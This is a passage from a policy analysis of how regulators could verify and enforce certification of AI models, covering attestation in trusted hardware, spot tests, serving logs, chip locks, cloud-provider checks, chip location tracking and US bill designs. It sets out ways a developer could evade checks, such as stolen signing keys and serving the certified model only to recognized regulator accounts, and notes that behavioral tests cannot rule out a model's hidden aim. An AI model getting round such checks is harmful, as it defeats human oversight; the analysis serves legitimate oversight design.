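Support for confidential computing is also patchy outside Nvidia's products. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, don't yet have it, but Gloria Z reports that Google mentions protected TPUs in its design for private AI. This matters because developers mix suppliers. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so a rule that required an attestation with every answer might force it to move some of its traffic to chips that can provide one.

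### Physical access to the machine

Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat the protections of some TEEs. An attacker who gets a chip's secret signing key can sign a statement that the certified model is running when it isn't. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit in its standard for releasing weights only to approved hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorized or stolen.

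Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly to keep out other software and the administrators of a cloud service. This is a problem for certification, because the party being checked may own the machine, keep it in its own building and have months to tamper with it.

At present, the problem makes it almost impossible to check which model a hostile state is using. A state can have its intelligence services attack the chips, keep inspectors out of the building and promise the engineers that they won't be prosecuted. It may also have influence over a chip maker. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such attackers.

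A domestic company would find it much harder to get away with cheating. It would have to ask skilled employees to commit a crime and then keep quiet about it for years. Inspectors can seal the racks, install cameras and turn up unannounced, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasizes that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A regulator can also keep a register of the company's chips. The company could use one stolen key to authenticate a thousand machines, but a single chip that appeared to do the work of a thousand would look suspicious. If the company rents its machines from a cloud provider, it would also need the provider's help to tamper with them.

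Trust in the chip maker is harder to avoid. Anyone who controls the master keys at Nvidia, Intel or AMD could produce a valid attestation for a machine that doesn't exist, and Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept. This matters less to the United States, where all three companies are based, than to a British or Korean regulator, who would be relying on foreign companies and indirectly on the US government. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several makers. This would make a false result harder to produce, but a leak from any one TEE would expose both the weights and the test questions.

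### What a regulator could do now

None of the following requires a developer to move its service into TEEs.

**Signed releases.** For every version it serves, the developer signs and publishes the list of hashes and the dates on which that version was in use. This works very well for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare it with the certificate. Outsiders can't compute the hash of a hosted model, so they have to rely on the developer's word, but the signed statement is precise enough for a court to establish whether it was false. Signing a list costs almost nothing. A commercial version, described in the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, also records how the model was trained and tested, and adds about 10% to the cost of computing.

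In a spot test, the regulator buys ordinary accounts, sends questions from the certification test and compares the answers with the certified model's. Suppose the certified model gets 80% of the questions right and a cheaper substitute gets 75%. About 590 questions would give a 90% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the substitute gets 79%, the same reliability would take about 14,000 questions. Spot tests are therefore good at catching a company that swaps in a much weaker model or turns off a filter, but poor at catching subtle changes. Like the other behavioral tests that Seth and Sankarapu criticize, they can't rule out that a model has a hidden aim.

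The company might also recognize the regulator's accounts and give the certified model only to them. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found this out by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI regulator could likewise ask real customers to mix some of the test questions into their normal work.

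**Serving logs.** The company records every request, its answer and the version that produced it, and publishes a hash of the log each day. An inspector picks entries at random and reruns them on the certified weights, which takes far less computing than rerunning parts of a training run. The odds are the same as for training segments, so 300 reruns have a 95% chance of exposing a company that names the wrong model in 1% of entries. This assumes that the company has saved its random seeds and that the inspector can reliably tell the two models apart despite rounding differences.

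The log contains private conversations, so the reruns might have to happen in a TEE. The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes a related arrangement in which an open-weight model inside a TEE repeatedly checks a company's practices for an outside auditor.

A company could also leave its uncertified traffic out of the log. The inspector can test for this by checking whether the regulator's own spot tests appear in the log. By the same arithmetic, 300 of these test requests would probably catch a company that leaves out 1% of requests at random. Gloria Z describes a stricter version, in which all traffic passes through a gateway and the auditor selects encrypted messages that the company must account for.

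**Penalties for false statements.** The law can require a named executive to declare that the system in use matches the certificate. If cheating saves a company $100 million and has a 10% chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If spot tests and log inspections raise the chance to 50%, the fine only has to exceed $200 million. The law can also deter the executive with the threat of prison and reward engineers, who know which version they installed, for reporting a false declaration. The declaration has to specify which differences the certificate permits, such as a new date in the system prompt. Otherwise the company can argue that it considered a compressed model with a weaker filter the same product.

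## Making chips and cloud providers refuse uncertified models

Fines and prison terms may deter a company from serving an uncertified model, but they can't stop a company that is willing to risk them. Hardware that runs a covered model only with a valid certificate could stop it, and so could a data center that enforces the same rule on the hardware it owns.

### A certificate check in the graphics chip

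*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that graphics chips load a model's weights only if the model has a certificate. The main concern is open-weight models. Their developers lose control of the copies, but anyone who runs a copy still needs chips.

The author would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. New chips tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so anyone who wanted the fastest hardware would eventually have to accept the check. CUDA's code is secret and outsiders can't modify it, so the author built a proof of concept on AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE) instead, and concluded that the biggest open questions were about economic incentives and industry agreement, not technical feasibility.

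Expecting chips to refuse uncertified models seems too optimistic. A graphics chip receives blocks of numbers and instructions to multiply them, and a weather simulation can look much the same as a language model. A check on the chip can recognize an approved model by its hash, but nothing identifies an unapproved model's numbers as an AI model. Blocking every large program without a certificate would also stop weather forecasters, and if the check blocked only files labeled as AI models, people would change the label.

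Fine-tuning makes this harder because every new version of a model has a new hash, and researchers and hobbyists fine-tune models for harmless purposes. One proposal is to require certificates only for dangerously capable models, such as those at Anthropic's ASL-3, the level at which the company adds stronger protections against weapons misuse and theft. But a chip can't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It could check the model's hash against a banned list, but a user could evade the check by changing a single weight. It could use the model's size, but some small models are dangerous and some large ones aren't.

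The post also leaves open who would issue the certificates and why Nvidia would agree to a feature that limits what its customers can run. A law could require the feature, at least in the United States.

One commenter would prefer to build the check into the chip, as Apple does in its devices, because software is easier to replace. But the commenter cites an expert's view that Nvidia's attestation technology probably hasn't been tested much, so skilled attackers might well find a flaw. Attackers have been trying to break Apple's protections for years, and according to the commenter, nobody has published a way to do it on a recent iPhone with recent software.

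### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). It would add a secure processor that monitors what goes into and out of the AI chip and blocks computations that break the rules. A sealed enclosure would protect the device, and a self-disabling mechanism would make the chip useless if someone tampered with it. Authorized parties could change the rules later by updating the device's built-in software.

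A FlexHEG rule would suit a training authorization better than a check on finished models. The weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed hash to certify, but the rule could apply to the training run itself. For example, the chips might stop after 10²⁵ FLOP until the regulator signs a statement that the latest checkpoint has passed a hacking test. In a run on 10,000 chips, each chip does a ten-thousandth of the work, so the secure processors would have to exchange signed totals. They would also have to monitor the connections between chips to prevent a developer from presenting one large run as thousands of small ones.

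Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also mention two simpler locks from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. One makes a chip stop working without a current license. The other limits which chips can connect to each other, so nobody can combine them into a large cluster. Both could restrict large training runs without identifying any particular model.

Some parts of FlexHEG already exist. Manufacturers have protected cryptographic processors with tamper-resistant enclosures for over 20 years, and open-source designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, are available. But FlexHEG as a whole was still a design in 2025, and neither Nvidia's recent announcements nor the chip bills now before Congress include anything like it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect early versions to be improvised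 from existing technology. They warn that commercial security designs are often too weak for this purpose, partly because chipmakers rush to release new products. They consider the enclosure especially difficult because engineers can't verify physical defenses as rigorously as a processor's logic.

Factories would also need inspection, since someone could build a weakness into the devices before they are sealed. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if an attacker had compromised 1,000 of them, and about a 10% chance if the attacker had compromised only 100.

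How much compromised chips matter depends on the rule. Breaking a limit on large training runs takes many of them, but Aarne and Petrie note that a few are enough to run or fine-tune a forbidden model, and one may be enough to steal a model's weights. FlexHEG would therefore be better at enforcing a training authorization than at preventing all use of uncertified models.

### How long it would take to replace the chips

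A new feature in chips does nothing about the chips already in data centers. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has the lock, that chips last five years, and that the computing power sold each year is g times what it was the year before. After t years, up to five, the share of all computing power that has the lock is:

(1 − g⁻ᵗ) / (1 − g⁻⁵)

If sales are flat, the share is simply t/5.

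| Growth in computing power sold | Time until half has the lock | Time until 90% has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% a year | 1.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Doubles every year | 1 year | 3 years |

The five-year lifetime is an assumption, but it matters less when sales grow quickly. If sales doubled every year and chips never wore out, chips with the lock would still provide 90% of computing power after 3.3 years.

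The larger delay may come before the first locked chip goes on sale. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives about four years from enactment as the longest timetable for that bill's stronger security features. If Congress passed a law requiring locks in December 2026 with the same timetable, chips sold before late 2030 might not need them. Locked chips would then provide 90% of computing power by some point between late 2033 and mid-2035. A software update to existing chips could be much faster, but only for chips that already have the necessary security features.

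Locking 99% of a country's AI chips could still leave a lot of unlocked computing power. If the country has 2 million chips, 20,000 would remain unlocked. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 58 days. Owners would also have a reason to keep old chips running, because a chip that runs any model might be worth more than a newer one that runs only certified models. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a register of the AI chips without the lock. A government could start one now, and it would be useful even if nobody ever built the lock.

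### What cloud providers could do now

Many developers rent their chips, so a government could enforce certification through cloud providers without new chips. The law would require providers to verify the identity of large customers, report large training runs, and refuse to run a covered model without a certificate.

A cloud provider can enforce such a rule well when it hosts the model itself and sells access to it, as Amazon does through Bedrock. It has the model file, so it can compare the file's hash with the certificate before loading the model.

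Refusing uncertified models is harder for a cloud provider when the customer rents whole machines and runs its own software. The provider still knows who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long, and it can measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. From this, it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A customer that rented 10,000 chips for 30 days, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, might have passed 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't have passed 10²⁶.

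The provider can't normally tell from this whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones, what data it used, or whether it was training a model at all. But heavy, regular traffic among thousands of machines suggests a single training run, while activity that rises in the morning and falls at night suggests a service with human users. A customer could disguise these patterns, though doing so would probably slow its work.

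A provider could often learn more by reading the memory of the rented machines, but customers would object, and a TEE would prevent it. The TEE could instead attest to the hash of the customer's weights. The provider could then check the certificate without seeing the weights or the customer's data, but the customer could still run something else on another virtual machine.

Customers might also divide their work among several providers or rent through shell companies. No single provider would notice this, but a regulator that received reports from all of them could add up the totals if the reports identified the real owners.

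The United States has created part of this system for foreign customers. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they appeared to be free to rent them in data centers elsewhere, and imports of AI chips to countries such as Malaysia rose sharply. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that will rent more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later starts renting them to such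 companies.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals the maximum power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 750 chips would take about five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and over four years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers customers operating at a much smaller scale than the leading developers, and it shows that a government is willing to make data centers investigate their customers at that level of detail.

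But the rule depends on who the customer is, not on whether the model is certified. An American company could rent a million chips to train an uncertified model without breaking the rule. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. A duty to refuse uncertified models at home would almost certainly need a new law.

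Requiring cloud providers to refuse uncertified models also does little to constrain developers that own their data centers. If Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no outside provider to refuse it. Even when the provider is a separate company, it may have a stake in the developer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. A regulator would have to inspect these companies directly instead of relying on the provider to police its customer.

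### Knowing where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China, is the hardware rule closest to becoming US law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to include the act in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

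The version that Huizenga offered in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported data-center chips had been diverted. Acceptable methods would include inspections, location checks by signal, and statements from a trusted company that all its chips were accounted for.

Such a check relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known location sends the chip a message and the chip sends back a signed reply that proves its identity. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a server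 in Singapore. A slow reply is less informative because the network may just be busy.

Nvidia's position on these checks has changed. In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet the requirements. They told him this privately and put nothing in writing.

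On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

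This suggests that political pressure can overcome some of a chipmaker's reluctance. But Nvidia would probably resist a model check much harder than a location check, because a model check could reduce sales to legitimate customers, while a location check mostly reduces sales to smugglers.

A location check also doesn't control what a chip runs. A chip in an approved building in Singapore can pass the check every hour while it trains an uncertified model. Huizenga's version doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or hardware changes, and its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, where many of the models that a US standard would cover run.

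Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned a bill that would also prevent chips from starting up without a proper export license. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before operating. This would stop unlicensed chips from working, but because the license would apply to the chip, a licensed chip could still run any model. To enforce a safety standard, the license would have to depend on what the chip was running, which again raises the problem of recognizing a covered model.

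Location checks still help indirectly. A regulator that knows where the chips are can decide which buildings to inspect and notice when 10,000 chips go missing. Rehman objects that the bill allows Commerce to record every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. That record may be the most useful part of the bill for a certification scheme, although the scheme would need similar records for domestic chips.

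### Privacy, control and failure

Companies don't want their chips to reveal their work to a government or a competitor. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse reply that FlexHEG can check the rules on the chip itself, without sending details elsewhere. This would protect secrets well if the rule were simple, such as a limit on FLOP. If the rule depended on a safety test, someone would still have to examine the model, perhaps in a trusted execution environment (TEE), before signing the permission to continue.

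Even location checks have met security objections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks could create weaknesses in systems that rely on the chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that there are any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. This overstates at least the June text, which only says that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch. Supporters of a certificate lock can't use this reply anyway, because a device that stops a chip from working without permission is a kill switch.

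Deciding who should control the mechanism is harder. A government that can block dangerous models could also use it against a political opponent's company or a newspaper's data center. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the whole design so that anyone can look for hidden functions, and requiring several authorized parties to approve any change to the rules. They have rival countries in mind as the approvers, each of which would refuse changes that hurt it. In one country, the government might appoint all the approvers, which would make the protection much weaker. Giving a vote to a court or to the opposition in the legislature would help, as would building some limits into the hardware that no update could change.

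Foreign customers would have no vote by default, so they might buy chips from another country, which would reduce the scheme's coverage. Huizenga's version addresses this risk even for location checks, by letting Commerce waive them if they burden US competitiveness too much.

If chips had to contact a government server before loading a model, an accidental outage at that server could also stop hospitals and banks from using AI. Checking certificates on the chip avoids this, and if licenses last for 90 days, engineers have time to fix the system that renews them. However, a revoked certificate may keep working for up to 90 days.

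Anyone who stole the signing key could approve any model or disable every chip. Requiring signatures from three of five separately held keys would make this harder. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival countries could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. This protects against a backdoor in either processor, but it makes accidental shutdowns more likely, because a fault in one is enough to stop the chip.

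A government could reduce these risks by phasing in the lock. At first the chips would only record which models failed the check, and the regulator could count how many of those were harmless before letting the chips block any models.

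## Who issues the certificate and who can block a release

A lock in a chip or a data center enforces the decisions of whoever signs the certificates. Someone has to test the model and judge the results, and someone needs the power to stop a release. One agency could do all of this, as the FAA does for aircraft. Most of the 2026 proposals divide the work among companies, private evaluators, officials and judges. The proposals differ most on what happens when these parties disagree or nobody decides in time.

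### The main designs

Anthropic has proposed a law that would require each covered developer to start using at least one independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main claims. A government agency could intervene if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, forbid new deployments until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

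Anthropic presents these powers as options, along with several possible limits. One limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and a qualified evaluator both concluded that a model was safe, government scientists who disagreed could do very little, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal.

OpenAI's June blueprint would let developers release a model whatever CAISI's tests found. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a time limit set by law, and recommend improvements. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran late for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal agencies couldn't use models that hadn't had a recognized safety evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

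Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that a private body test AI models before release. TechCentral reports that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices Wall Street with industry funding and government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent technical experts. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

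ARI wants government examiners from the start. One team would test models, and another would inspect each company's safety practices, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest banks. Private verifiers could join later, but only for risks where the government had certified that there were enough good verifiers. ARI also wants each developer's framework to set out when the developer must stop. If a developer and its examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants development or deployment to halt until they settle the dispute.

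Under the FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives bill, the largest developers would each have to hire a licensed private verifier, called an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would report every six months, including on models the company used only internally. Developers could release a model without waiting for a report, but the Secretary of Commerce could block the release with an emergency order.

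| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If the check is late | Appeals | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | Developer and independent evaluator | An agency or a court | The agency may forbid new deployments | Fast court review | Rise with revenue and repeated violations |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Only the developer | Developer may release | Not needed, since CAISI can't block | No amounts given |
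| Hassabis | Industry-funded body | That body, once a pass is mandatory | Not settled | Not settled | No access to the US market |
| ARI | Government, perhaps joined later by IVOs | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | An emergency order lapses without a timely ruling | Ordinary appeals | No amounts given |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | Secretary of Commerce | Release doesn't wait | Agency hearing, then federal court | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

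Only the later stage of Hassabis's plan sets a full requirement for approval before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless an official intervenes. This default matters because safety tests often don't settle whether a model is safe or dangerous. Such a model stays off the market if release requires permission, but can be released if officials have only an emergency power to block it.

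### The bills before Congress

If an IVO decides on March 1 that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act requires it to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the order takes effect on March 5, the developer has until March 15 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses on April 19 at the latest, and the Secretary must issue a final order by then. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding that the danger still exists.

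An order can stop training and internal use as well as release. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to models fine-tuned from the dangerous model and to later models trained largely on its answers. This partly closes the distillation loophole in the bill's coverage rule, but only after an emergency has begun.

The bill is weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. If an IVO finds a company's precautions inadequate, the company has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The IVO then gives an opinion on whether the plan is good enough, and the company reports it to Commerce. The bill penalizes a company that doesn't hire an IVO, denies it access or fails to report, but it doesn't clearly penalize one that openly declines to fix the problem. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to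 make companies fix such problems early.

The daily fines are also small for the richest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so a $1 million fine is less than 1% of that. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million, or about 7% of a day's revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists this fine alongside criminal charges for willful violations. Scaling fines with revenue, as Anthropic suggests, would avoid this problem of size.

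Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. On November 19, she published an outline of a revised version. The original would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would let states keep stricter laws, though the full text wasn't yet public. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

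Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The Secretary of Commerce might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

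Anthropic began circulating its own bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only Commerce could seek to suspend a model, and that it would have to ask a federal judge. The judge would need to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. This is much narrower than the "significant risk" in Anthropic's June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The narrow grounds seem a bigger weakness than the need for a judge's approval, which needn't cause much delay because courts can issue temporary orders within hours.

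The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. It might therefore not have covered this year's breach at Hugging Face, which began during an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

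The two House bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the section on those orders. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, a court might find that Homeland Security couldn't use its new power when a model posed that kind of risk.

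None of these bills has become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### How many evaluators there are and what they can see

US law doesn't yet define what makes an evaluator qualified, so nobody can give a meaningful count of qualified evaluators. There are no licensed IVOs. Organizations such as METR and Apollo Research already evaluate leading models, but ARI concludes that there is no healthy market of private verifiers, and Anthropic agrees that there is no mature one. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs.

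Evaluators' access matters as much as their number. An evaluator with only the public version of a model can test its refusals, but needs internal documents and staff interviews to judge the company's security or its plans for handling a misbehaving model.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and must trust much of what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information and look more closely at how the company operates. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and level 4 requires continuous checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because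 the higher levels aren't yet practical.

These levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, not safety, so a level 4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company was reckless. Such an audit would also need something like the training records, random reruns and attestations described earlier, because a deceptive company could give auditors false but consistent documents.

Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators read unredacted risk reports, test a developer's most capable models and ask questions. They could publish their criticisms, including of how the company treated them, as long as they protected trade secrets. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs could request any records, systems and staff they reasonably needed, and would have to report any important limit on their access. Both proposals would probably allow something close to level 2, but neither would reliably expose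 a company that was hiding a second set of records.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn with current access. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal company data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

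So an evaluator with inside access was able to contradict the company publicly. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. Anthropic's own framework recommends that people with only public information be able to reach about the same conclusion about risk as people who have seen everything, and it's hard to see how they could here.

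The redactions may still have been justified. A certification scheme can keep evidence from the public if the official who decides can see it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted report and its supporting material, and Commerce could review whether the public version omitted too much.

### Developers choosing lenient evaluators

Suppose each of five honest evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a weak safety plan. If the regulator assigns one at random, the plan has a 20% chance of approval. If the developer can consult all five and then hire the most favorable, that chance rises to 67%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Evaluators who want repeat business also have a reason to be lenient.

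Anthropic's October bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator could still expect to lose the next contract after a harsh report. The FRONTIER Act adds licensing and conflict-of-interest rules but lets the developer choose its IVO.

Anthropic's June framework proposes a better remedy. The government would rate evaluators on the rigor of their work and could randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. ARI would send all fees through a government-run fund, rotate evaluators and limit their staff's moves to the companies they examine. In the last phase of ARI's plan, each developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another for each kind of risk. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. This pairing is probably the strongest protection proposed,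 because another evaluator's work could expose a lenient one.

ARI would also cap the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one developer. The cap can't be very strict in such a small market. If there are only four developers and they pay equal fees, an evaluator that works for all four and has no other income gets 25% from each.

Another dispute is whether injured people should be able to sue an IVO. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed willful misconduct. This protection would attract more firms, since few could insure themselves against billions of dollars in claims. ARI would allow some protection while the government was also examining the same risks, but would reduce it once people depended on the IVO's work.

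Fathom argues that competing verifiers will stay accountable because the government can revoke the license of one whose work proves unreliable. The threat of revocation would work well if failures were frequent, but catastrophes should be rare. If a careless verifier approves a company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen in ten years. The regulator therefore has to check the verifier's work directly. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and ARI proposes that government staff permanently carry out a share of all examinations.

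### Industry capture

Hassabis's body would rely on funding from the companies it tested and, at first, on their voluntary cooperation. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that comparable international standards bodies worked because countries or firms that ignored them faced real penalties. He warned that a process limited to the companies would solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be doing something, TechCentral reports.

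An independent majority on the board would help, as would a compulsory fee that a company couldn't withhold after a bad result. But the board's experts might still come from the industry or hope to work in it. Under ARI's plan, developers can contribute evidence on what the standards should contain, but only the government can set them, and private verifiers cannot make or interpret rules.

Government examiners can also become too close to companies, especially if they need the companies' help to understand the technology. Rotating examiners and limiting their moves to jobs at those companies address this, but make it harder to hire from a small pool of experts.

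### Political favoritism

An official who can stop a release can use that power against a company the administration dislikes. After Commerce used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, the R Street Institute called the order "a standing policy tool" that could be used against any inconvenient company, according to TechCentral. Hassabis's plan would make testing more predictable but leave the export powers in place.

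The FRONTIER Act would bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. To order such a restriction under the Act, the Secretary would have to give written reasons, show the developer the evidence and state what would end the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days. These rules would make it much harder to restrict a model by inventing a danger, but an administration might still get around them by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

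The Secretary would still be a political appointee and could issue an order even if the department's under secretary for AI security disagreed. Anthropic's option of acting only through a court is safer in this respect, because a judge would have to agree before the restriction took effect, except perhaps in an emergency.

Favoritism toward a friendly company is harder to prevent, because the company won't appeal if the Secretary ignores a warning about its model. Anthropic would require the same standards for all models with equivalent capabilities, but someone would have to enforce that rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive the IVOs' reports and could sue a company that broke the verification rules. They couldn't issue an emergency order themselves, though a published warning would make it more embarrassing for the Secretary not to act.

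### Delay and shortage of staff

A slow or understaffed reviewer can keep a useful model off the market for months. OpenAI's remedy is to let the developer release the model when time runs out, but this means a model can be released before its review is finished. A government could then weaken the rule by underfunding CAISI. A developer could also benefit from answering questions slowly, so the time limit should start only when CAISI has the access it needs.

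If a review runs late, it might be better to allow a limited release, perhaps to a few thousand vetted users, while the evaluators finish. The developer would get some income and experience but still have a reason to help complete the tests. Thirty days is enough for automated tests, but the most demanding expert attacks can take longer, so some of that work has to begin before the model is finished.

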